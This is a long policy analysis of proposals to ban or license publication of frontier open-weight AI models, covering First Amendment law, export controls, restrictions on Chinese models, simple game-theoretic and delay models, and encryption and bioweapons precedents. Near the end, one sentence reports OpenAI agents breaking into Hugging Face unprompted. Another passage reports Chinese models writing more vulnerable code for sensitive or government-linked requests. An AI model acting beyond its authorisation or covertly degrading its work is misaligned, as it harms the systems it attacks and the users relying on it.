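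Under either form of scrutiny, a ban on every model above a compute threshold would be harder to defend than a ban on models that fail a test, because the threshold ban would also cover harmless models. The government would have trouble explaining how a ban prevents attacks if people can already download an equally capable Chinese model. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) told the NTIA that the government might need to tailor its rules for open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

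### What a lawful licence would need

It is unclear whether model weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that lawmakers should include First Amendment protections in any regime that licenses weights, without waiting for the courts. These protections would add little burden, and a court that later decided weights were speech could strike down a scheme without them.

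The standard protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to decide within a short, fixed time. To block a film, the board had to go to court and prove its case, and the court had to rule promptly. Later decisions added that officials who issue licences need clear standards, so that they can't refuse people just because they dislike them.

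Several of the American proposals would have difficulty meeting these requirements if weights were speech. S. 2938 sets no deadline for finishing a test. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer that disagreed with the NSA's recommendations would presumably have to go to court itself. Anthropic's draft is closest to *Freedman* on this point because the government would need a judge's approval before blocking a release.

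Clear standards may be harder to write than deadlines. CAISI can already measure what models do with their safeguards removed, but Tech Policy Press's *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* finds no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions. A licensing law could set one, for example by barring publication of a model that completes a specified attack without help. Testers would have to revise the standard as defences improved.

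A president probably could not create a licensing regime for AI alone. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that licensing would require a new statute. On a Lawfare podcast, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, discussed the executive branch's lack of clear authority to require vetting before models are released. Even with a statute, an agency can take years to write detailed regulations, and Mark and Scher warn that the models may change faster than the rules.

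### Export law and the rule of January 2025

Export control might seem quicker than legislation, since the Commerce Department used it against Anthropic without a new law. The law also fits weights better than hosted access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt and receives an answer never obtains the underlying technology, so the department may have had no power to restrict foreigners' access inside the United States. Giving someone the weights probably does release the technology.

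Export rules generally exempt software and technology that the developer has already published, partly to protect free access to information. Under a rule covering model weights, a developer might therefore need a licence to send them privately to one customer in France, but not to post them online for anyone to download.

Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow the exemption. The department already does this for guns, and its rules still cover certain files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a firearm. A similar exception for dangerous weights would revive the First Amendment argument. The government's best reply is that weights are close to object code, which weakens the claim that they are speech. But that reply might create another problem, because the rule that treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export expressly excludes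 object code. Sending the files abroad would still be an export.

The Biden administration kept the exemption when it wrote the first export rule for weights, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published on 13 January 2025. The rule mainly controlled advanced chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that it also introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Open-weight models and smaller closed models were excluded, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

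The rule covered only closed models for both practical and political reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that nobody can contain the worldwide spread of weights once they are published. A licence for a closed model can still keep the files in a few secure places. On the political side, Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points to the backlash against SB 1047 for including open models. Because the rule left out open models, a developer could escape it by publishing a closed model's weights.

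The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before most of it was due to take effect, saying the rule had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review treats the weights control as rescinded, while Tech Policy Press describes it as "currently not enforced". Either way, the control has never restricted the publication of a model. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

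Controls aimed at particular countries would work especially badly for published weights. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and a permitted user could still share the files with others. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control when they publish, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint must be something people need and a government can reach. Before release, that is the developer. Afterwards, the best chokepoints are probably the computers needed to run the model and the companies that own them.

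### Enforcing a ban before and after release

A government has by far the most power before release. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, so the developer is usually a well-known company with money and staff in the country. A court can order it not to publish, and large fines or prison sentences would give its executives good reason to obey. But officials have to know a release is coming, and a start-up might not have to tell them.

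A ban on publication alone would also be easy to evade, because a company could send the weights to a foreign subsidiary to publish. To prevent this, the law would have to cover private transfers abroad, as the 2025 rule did for closed models. It would also need security requirements to guard against leaks. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

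There are options between publishing a model and keeping it on the developer's servers. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists some, including licences for companies that receive the weights and a staged release in which access widens as the developer learns more about the risks. Such a scheme could let vetted researchers study the model, which might help the government defend its rule in court. But each additional recipient is another place from which the weights could leak.

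After publication, the government could order Hugging Face and other American websites to remove a model. *Corley* provides some support, since the order in that case barred the defendant from posting the DVD program or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. People kept sharing the program anyway. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up terabytes and is much harder to share, so removing it from the main websites would stop many casual users. Someone with a fast connection could still get it from a foreign site or a file-sharing network.

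The government might achieve more by regulating companies that run the model for others. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which argues against export controls, says that these companies are often best placed to act against misuse. They have the same controls over their users as the developer of a closed model. Few people own hardware that can run the largest models, so many users depend on such companies. But an attacker could rent servers and install the model privately, as CAISI did for its tests, and the server company might not know what was running.

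American officials can do very little about copies already abroad. They can ask another government to act, or restrict the sale of chips and computing power that people there would need to run the model. These restrictions may slow the spread of a capability without preventing it. They also affect legitimate users, and become less effective as smaller models gain the same abilities.

### Keeping foreign weights out

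Because users could replace a withheld American model with a Chinese one, a publication ban seems to need a matching bar on foreign weights.

In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, Senator Hawley proposed the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. According to Just Security, it would have banned imports of all AI models from China and exports of American models to China. The export ban might also have worked as a publication ban. Since anyone in China could try to download a model from a public website, a cautious American developer might have stopped publishing models altogether.

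The question came up again in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. American officials accused the company of training it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had come out too late to influence K3 much. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia chips, according to the think tank CEPA.

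Officials considered declaring a national emergency and restricting transactions involving Chinese models, banning the models from government systems, or requiring companies to disclose that they used them. Milder options included warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Ball, who now works for OpenAI, favoured official guidance that would make using Chinese models a regulatory risk. Such guidance could discourage banks and hospitals from using the models even without a formal ban, and it would be harder to challenge in court than an order.

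As MacCarthy explains, the officials wanted to retaliate against Chinese companies for allegedly copying American models, not to discourage open weights in general. They would have had the same complaint if the Chinese models had been closed.

By early December 2026, neither Congress nor the administration had barred American companies from using Chinese weights. Some states and federal agencies had kept DeepSeek's app off work devices since early 2025. The CHINA FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which Gottheimer and the Republican Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would go further. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill was still in committee in mid-November and will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. It is the easiest of these measures to defend legally, because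 a government has wide freedom to decide what it buys and what its employees install.

### Emergency powers and sanctions lists

Restricting private companies would require a stronger legal basis. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, and a 2019 executive order already declares one over foreign adversaries' technology. Harvard Law Review calls that order a poor basis for the June directive because it was designed for imports. That design would be an advantage if the government used the order to restrict Chinese weights.

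But under the Berman Amendment, the Act does not allow the president to restrict "informational materials". Federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and in 2024 Congress passed a separate law against the app's Chinese ownership. Moonshot's American users could argue that weights are informational materials too. They could add a First Amendment claim, because the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign publications, including propaganda. That claim would be stronger if the government also barred hosted access, since users would then have no lawful way to use the model.

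Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hinted at sanctions on Chinese companies that copy American models. A Treasury sanctions listing would generally bar Americans from doing business with Moonshot. They could no longer pay for its hosted service, and companies that need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to K3 could not sign one. But someone who had already downloaded the weights would not need to deal with Moonshot to run them.

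The Commerce Department's Entity List does even less to keep foreign models out, because it restricts exports to listed companies. The department added Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, in January 2025, but Americans could still download its GLM-5.2 model in 2026.

Just Security recommends that companies with complaints about copying go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents or rely on stolen trade secrets. Companies would at least need evidence to bring a case there. But in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical goods and not data sent electronically. The commission therefore probably couldn't block downloads of Kimi K3, though it might be able to stop a shipment of hard drives containing the model.

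### Would a bar work?

How well a bar on foreign weights would work depends on its purpose. Most established companies would obey it, because their lawyers, insurers and customers would insist. That would protect American developers' sales and reduce the risk of hidden flaws in important systems. It would do much less to prevent misuse, as Amodei pointed out in July. If a government adopted a bar to make a publication ban effective, it would stop law-abiding companies from switching to Chinese models, but the people it was most worried about could still get them.

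A ban on Chinese models is hard to define because other developers build on them. In June 2026 Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, as Lawfare reported, and Nvidia has published a compressed version of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. A ban that covered only models released by Chinese companies would miss both. A ban that covered every descendant would also cover most of the large open models that American developers had published by mid-2026, because those were adapted from Chinese ones. The government would still have to decide whether a model counts as Chinese if its developer trained it on a Chinese model's answers but didn't use that model's weights.

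Enforcement would be difficult even with a clear definition. Investigators can sometimes recognise a lightly altered model by comparing its weights with the original's, but heavy retraining makes this harder. A company that buys software may not know which model its supplier uses. The same problem would arise in government purchasing under the CHINA FIREWALL Act, although agencies could require suppliers to certify what is in their products.

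Start-ups would bear much of the cost of a ban on Chinese models. Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die". That is probably an exaggeration, since many could switch to American open models or pay for closed ones, but some would lose their price advantage or have to rebuild their products. The Manhattan Institute instead proposes making Chinese models less attractive. American laboratories would receive limited protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk tests. This would reduce dependence on Chinese models by encouraging American laboratories to do what a publication ban would forbid.

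Just Security suggests requiring every model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before entering the American market, whatever the developer's nationality. This would be easier to defend against accusations of protectionism and would give foreign developers a way to comply. But a Chinese company can publish a model without entering the American market in any ordinary sense. If Moonshot declined the tests, officials would again have to act against American websites and users.

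China might also retaliate. Banning American models would do the United States little harm, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. Restricting other exports could hurt much more, as China showed in 2025 when it tightened controls on rare-earth minerals during a trade dispute. It could also tell its developers to stop publishing weights. American start-ups would see that as a punishment, but it would be what people who want to keep dangerous models private had hoped for.

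## What does a country gain or lose by restricting publication alone?

If one country bans its developers from publishing their most capable models while other countries don't, the ban works only until someone abroad publishes an equally good model. After that, the country still has the disadvantages of the ban but few of its benefits. How much it gains therefore depends largely on how long it takes for such a model to be published abroad.

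### A simple model of delay

Suppose a domestic developer finishes a model today and would publish the weights at once if the law allowed it. An equally capable foreign model comes out d months later. Count how long the public is exposed to that capability over the next T months, and assume that every month of exposure does the same harm. Without a ban the exposure lasts T months, and with one it lasts T − d months, so the ban removes at most

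d / T

of it. The true share could be lower, because a thief or an unhappy employee might put the weights online sooner.

In this purely illustrative model, a ban removes none of the exposure over two years (T = 24) if an equal foreign AI model is already available (d = 0), a sixth if one arrives after four months, and half if one arrives after a year.

The best open models are roughly two to eight months behind the best closed ones, which would put the share between a twelfth and a third. But that assumes the ban would stop American companies from publishing their flagship models, which they already keep closed. A ban would mostly block models made by companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab. An equally capable Chinese model would often have been published already, so d would be close to zero. A ban adopted today would therefore mainly guard against companies changing their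 minds later, for example if OpenAI decided to publish a frontier model.

How long a ban delays access also depends on the hardware each model needs. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical study of release policies, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on one. If the withheld model were small and its foreign equal enormous, many people who could have run the domestic model could not run the foreign one, so the ban would keep the capability from them for longer than d months.

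### What the simple model leaves out

Foreign developers may build on domestic weights, in which case a ban also slows them down. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would match an American model in four months if it could study the published weights, and in six months if it couldn't. The ban then removes a quarter of the two-year exposure instead of a sixth.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the military, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Such use was a serious concern then, but it is probably less important now that American developers adapt many of their large open models from Chinese ones. Chinese companies can also copy the best American models by distillation, which a publication ban would not stop. The Manhattan Institute notes that the National Security Agency and other agencies warned in September 2026 of "industrial-scale"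 copying by this method.

Harm is also unlikely to be the same every month. Suppose monthly harm halves every six months as defenders repair their systems. The effect of a four-month ban then depends on when defenders start work. If they start when a company announces the closed model, the ban prevents the four worst months of harm, or about 39 percent of the two-year total. If they start only when someone publishes the weights, the ban delays all the harm by four months, which reduces the two-year total by about 4 percent.

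Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that using these buffers well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop the capability from spreading. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly argues that limits on who has a capability become harder to maintain as smaller groups become able to train systems that have it, so society also needs ways to prevent dangerous uses, block attacks and recover from them. Closed developers' lead already gives society some time to adapt. A national ban adds to that time only if a domestic developer would otherwise have published before any foreign one.

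Defenders may also fail to finish in time. Commey calculates the chance that a selected group of defenders has its protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, adversaries find a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

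In Commey's main example, which uses assumed numbers, defenders need about five months on average to prepare, and adversaries need a little over a year to find a substitute. A four-month head start then succeeds about half the time, and a one-year head start about 70 percent of the time. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only 72 percent of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. In a more pessimistic example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year head start then succeeds 11 percent of the time, and extending it barely helps.

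A ban also delays some people more than others. A foreign intelligence agency may be able to steal weights or copy a hosted model, while the security staff of a small hospital probably can't. In Commey's main example, sophisticated adversaries have a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year and ordinary defenders have a 50 percent chance, so withholding the model puts the defenders at a disadvantage. But casual criminals have the fewest alternatives, so a ban may delay them most. Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions and found controlled access best in 18 percent of them. That share was 8 percent with narrower ranges of assumptions and 32 percent with wider ones. These percentages show how much the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured, but they are not the odds that a ban is right.

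### Two ways the payoffs could look

The delay model treats d as fixed, but a foreign government could restrain its own developers, and the first country's actions might influence whether it does. Game theorists describe this kind of situation with a table of payoffs. The numbers below are invented, higher is better, and each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each country does better by publishing whatever the other does.

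| | China restrains | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US publishes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restricts publication, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by publishing and 3 by restricting it too, perhaps because American models win the customers that Chinese ones give up. If China publishes, the United States gets 1 by publishing and 0 by restricting publication. China faces the same choice, so both publish and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restricted it.

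In a *stag hunt*, each country prefers to restrict publication if the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag.

| | China restrains | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| US publishes | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs make sense if publishing frontier weights creates a danger that outweighs the gain in customers. But once one country has published, the danger exists anyway, so the other may as well publish too and compete for customers. Mutual restraint and mutual publication are therefore both stable, and the difficulty is getting each country to trust that the other won't publish.

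Whether to move first depends on which payoff table is right. Suppose the United States permanently bans publication, and China then chooses between a payoff of 4 and a payoff of 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, China gets the 4 by publishing, so it publishes and the United States gets 0. In the stag hunt, China gets the 4 by not publishing, so it refrains and the United States gets its best possible result.

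If the two countries in the stag hunt have to decide at the same time, then with these numbers restraint is the better choice only if the other country is more than two-thirds likely to restrain. If mutual restraint were worth 10 instead of 4, a likelihood of just over 22 percent would be enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the general point that the worse a race to build superintelligence is compared with cooperation, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will cooperate, so imperfect inspections can still be useful.

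### Which table fits?

Most of the relevant theory is about building AI and doesn't apply directly to publishing it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. With a multiple of 1, a country at 10 facing a rival at 8 has a security of 2. If the country stops building and the rival reaches 11, the country's security falls to −1. But a publication ban does not stop anyone from building. The country's security stays at 2 if it withholds its model's weights, but falls to 0 if it publishes them and the rival uses them to reach 10. On this measure, a country gains by withholding even if no other country does. Publishing can be the better choice only if other benefits count too, such as customers, influence or the work that outsiders do on an open model.

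Two other models suggest that the leader and the follower may face different incentives. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a possible moratorium on superintelligence and finds four situations, depending on the size of the lead, the winner's advantage and how much harm a catastrophe would do. Both countries may race, both may pause, or each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

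In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies whose progress becomes dangerous when it gets too far ahead of safety research. Both race if the danger is low, racing cannot last if it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Even in the cooperative pattern they describe, the company that is behind races until it catches up. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

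Something similar could happen with publication. A company whose model is months behind can attract users by giving it away, so Chinese developers have reason to keep publishing until they catch up. Whether they publish a model that leads the field would be better evidence of their preferences than their decisions about trailing models. Alibaba has already kept its new Qwen4-Max closed.

Publishing is also harder to hide than building, which helps countries cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh find restraint harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress, because a cheat can gain a large lead before anyone responds. A country can't secretly publish a model for everyone to download, so the other country would know within hours. It could respond by letting its own developers publish, although neither country could take back what was already public.

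Evidence about the Chinese government's preferences is mixed. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to reach human-level general AI. This supports the view that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, since cheap open models help a technology spread. China's official 2025 plan for global AI governance also called for cross-border open-source communities.

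In October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on some advanced AI technology. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists criteria that include 10²⁶ operations of training compute and two trillion parameters, a size that Kimi K3 exceeds. The controls would not apply to access through hosted services. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* presents the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, not that it is about to. A government might want that power to keep valuable technology at home or to gain leverage over foreign users, so the draft is weak evidence that Beijing fears misuse.

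Better evidence would come from choices in which China gives something up. The stag hunt would look more likely if Chinese officials held back a dangerous model when no American company had published an equal, or if they offered to accept checks on Chinese laboratories in return for checks on American ones. The prisoner's dilemma would look more likely if Chinese companies responded to an American ban by publishing sooner and advertising to the customers the ban had cut off. CEPA expects Beijing to be careful with anything truly catastrophic because the Communist Party wants to survive. That may be true of a model that could help cause a pandemic but not of one that is merely good at hacking, so the two countries could be in a stag hunt over biology and a prisoner's dilemma over software.

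### Arguments for moving first

Besides gaining time for defence, a country that acts alone may gain credibility. A government that asks others to restrain their developers is in an awkward position if its own developers are publishing similar models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which a state tries to convince a rival that it wouldn't abuse a decisive advantage. In the paper's signalling games, how much a state gains by breaking its word depends partly on the signal it sent. A law that costs domestic companies money, and that only Congress can repeal, should be more convincing than a speech about restraint.

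Chinese officials might not be impressed by an American publication ban, because it would protect the leading American companies from domestic competitors that give models away. They could reasonably conclude that the United States had done its biggest companies a favour and given up very little. A ban would be more persuasive if it came with a visible sacrifice by those companies, such as mandatory testing of their closed models.

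A country that moves first also gives others a rule to copy. It has to decide which models to cover, how to test them and who may appeal, and other countries can adopt a working law more easily than a proposal. Governments already seem to borrow from each other in this field. The Chinese draft uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's vetoed bill, the Biden administration's export rule and the FRONTIER Act. But the threshold serves different purposes in these texts, so sharing it doesn't mean that governments agree on what to do with the models above it.

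The last argument for acting alone is that a country should not arm its rivals. After the report about Llama and the Chinese military, Representative Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Congress needed the ENFORCE Act to "keep American AI out of China's hands." Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* says the bill could in effect have prohibited American developers from publishing weights. Against McCaul's case, it argues that the Llama model dated from early 2023 and that China already had domestic models as good as American open ones. That argument has become stronger since 2024 for ordinary releases. It wouldn't apply to an American model well ahead of anything in China, and withholding the weights of such a model would deny a rival the most.

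### Arguments for waiting

The most common objection is that users will switch to foreign models, and many already have without any ban. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report by Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China. In August, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, told the committees that they chose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Anysphere built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Permissive licences probably also encourage the use of Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute reports that 81 percent of Chinese models released above 20 billion parameters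 carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29 percent of American ones.

Users who switch to Chinese models may also take on new risks. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. In June 2026 the contractor Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. If a US ban led developers to switch to such models, some American software could become less secure.

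Still, losing market share doesn't necessarily make misuse easier. If a start-up replaces an American model with Kimi for customer service, the United States loses business, but attackers gain the dangerous capability that the ban was meant to withhold only if the foreign model has it too. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* claims that the eighteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June gave Chinese open-weight developers a boost. But Chinese models already had a large share of OpenRouter's traffic before June, so any boost added to a strong existing trend.

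Critics of a ban also worry that it would cause a country to lose influence abroad. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls can buy time but argues that ending American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Universities, start-ups and governments that can't afford to train a frontier model will build on whichever open one is available, and the country that produced it will gain influence over standards. AEI's *Beijing wants to lock down AI. Washington should open it up* notes that American operating systems, cloud computing and internet companies became global standards because people wanted to use them, which brought profits and talent to the United States.

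AEI's examples can also support the opposite argument, because many of those products were proprietary. Microsoft made Windows a standard without giving away its source code. American companies might keep their influence by selling good hosted models at lower prices, but the June shutdown makes this harder than it was for Windows.

Developers might also leave. According to CEPA, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, interned at Google and Meta, and turned down a job at Apple before going home to start the company. He left without a publication ban, and a ban would give researchers who care about openness one more reason to work elsewhere. A frontier laboratory is much harder to move than a person because it needs thousands of advanced chips and the money to run them. A country with most of the world's chips can expect to keep most of its laboratories, at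 least until other countries catch up.

Finally, a country that restricts publication without getting anything in return may have nothing left to offer in negotiations. China would have less reason to make concessions for American restraint that it already enjoys. This objection is strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a temporary one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, China gets 4 while the United States restrains alone. If the American ban will expire unless China joins, China has to compare 3 from mutual restraint with 1 once both publish, and joining looks better. This works only if China believes that the United States will resume publishing and will notice if China cheats.

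Lawfare rejects the claim that American rules would amount to unilateral disarmament. It says the claim wrongly assumes that China is unwilling or unable to regulate its own AI industry, though it concedes that heavy-handed rules can slow a fast-moving field. The Chinese draft partly supports this view, since a government preparing to license exports of its best models is plainly willing to restrict them. But the draft does not show that China would restrict its models because the United States had restricted its own.

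### Encryption in the 1990s

The encryption export controls that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court are the usual example of a unilateral restriction that failed. Export licences were easy to get only for products with weakened encryption, usually with 40-bit keys, so Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption to Americans and a weaker version to most of the world. In August 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the weaker version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

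People abroad could still get strong encryption. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free program for encrypting email, spread overseas soon after its release in 1991. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. Some work also moved abroad. RSA Data Security, a leading American company, opened an Australian subsidiary and hired local programmers to sell strong encryption from there.

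The United States persuaded other countries to restrict encryption exports for a while. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict exports of mass-market encryption products with keys longer than 64 bits. But in January 2000 the United States lifted most of its restrictions on retail encryption, and the group dropped its limit that December.

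The controls let American intelligence agencies read more foreign messages, because many people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser even though better products existed. In 1996 a National Research Council committee recommended that the government relax the controls gradually but not eliminate them. In terms of the delay model, ordinary users took longer to switch than the release dates of foreign products would suggest, though people with something to hide had more reason to switch quickly. The controls also harmed defenders for years. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

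Frontier AI models differ from encryption software in cost and in the harm they can do. A few good programmers could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics, so the United States could never have negotiated with every possible supplier. Frontier models need expensive chips, and most of the leading foreign publishers are companies in one country, whose government could stop them. Encryption mainly protects its users, and the US government objected that it could no longer read their messages. A model that finds software flaws can be used to attack strangers, so the case for delay is stronger, provided that restrictions actually cause one. The encryption controls also left Americans free to use strong products at home, whereas a publication ban would keep the weights from domestic users too.

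### Biological weapons

The history of biological weapons is more encouraging for a country that moves first, at least initially. On 25 November 1969, without waiting for the Soviet Union, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. His advisers doubted the weapons' military value, since their effects were hard to predict and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that American work would help smaller countries develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction, a concern similar to the modern argument about aiding rivals.

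Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons in the summer of 1969, but the Soviet Union insisted on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. It dropped this demand in March 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons helped, though it was not the only cause, because the treaty's supporters could point to a major power that had already done what they were asking of everyone.

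The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union cheated. In the years after signing, it built up a huge secret weapons programme, much of it hidden inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still running a secret programme too. Nixon's restraint was real, but without inspections it did not convince the people running the Soviet programme.

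Nixon probably couldn't have got inspections in exchange for giving up the weapons, since the Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors on its territory throughout this period. The United States also lost little by going first, because it didn't think it needed the weapons. In terms of the payoff tables, restraint was its better choice whatever the Soviet Union did, so from the American side this was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt.

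The biggest difference from AI is that biological weapons had no customers, and no American company relied on them to build its products. When Nixon renounced them, he could also draw on a widespread revulsion against germ warfare that went back at least to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, whereas many people regard open-weight models as a public good. He also gave up the weapons themselves, while a government that bans only publication still lets its companies build and sell the same models.

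A publication agreement would also be easier to monitor than the 1972 convention. The Soviet Union hid its programme for nearly two decades, but a country that let its developers publish frontier weights would be breaking its promise in public. Discovering a violation would help less, however, because Russia could close laboratories and destroy stocks, but nobody could delete every copy of a model from computers around the world.

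## How do China, the European Union and the United States define control over a model?

A treaty on publication would have to define what governments are controlling, because "control" can currently mean three things. Export licences and publication bans govern who may obtain a model's weights. Content rules and product-safety laws govern what an AI service may produce or do for the public. For people who worry about AI systems acting on their own, control means that humans can direct, correct and stop a system.

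A model can be under control in one sense and out of control in another. An engineer in Munich who downloads Kimi K3 can stop her copy whenever she likes by unplugging her server, but Moonshot can't decide who has the weights, and no regulator checks the answers she gets. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had kept their weights private, so a publication ban would not have prevented the attack.

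China has binding rules for AI services offered to the public and is drafting rules for model weights. The European Union regulates models mainly as products, and the US government has mostly intervened over access to them.

### China's rules for public services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", keep out content that incites people to overthrow the state, and take legal responsibility for what their services produce. Companies that only research a model or use it internally are exempt, according to *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a guide for foreign companies by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

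If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical document from February 2024 describes the assessment. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of a sample acceptably. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

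Most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination, business ethics and personal rights. The document tells developers to pay attention to long-term dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for them. A model could therefore do well in the assessment and still be very good at hacking.

An app that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a simpler registration with the local regulator and must show users the model's name and filing number. Mercedes-Benz's Chinese voice assistant, for example, runs on a ByteDance model, while Siemens filed its own model in December 2025. In both cases the company responsible is a legal entity inside China. The regulator can have a foreign service blocked if it reaches the Chinese public without complying, so serving Chinese users directly from abroad is hardly practical.

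These duties fall on whoever runs the service. A company that hosts a downloaded model for the Chinese public has to file or register, even if it had no part in training the model, but someone who runs the same weights privately does not. It is less clear whether the duties apply to services for business customers. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, some lawyers think a fixed group of corporate clients isn't "the public", while others would include any standard product sold to businesses in general.

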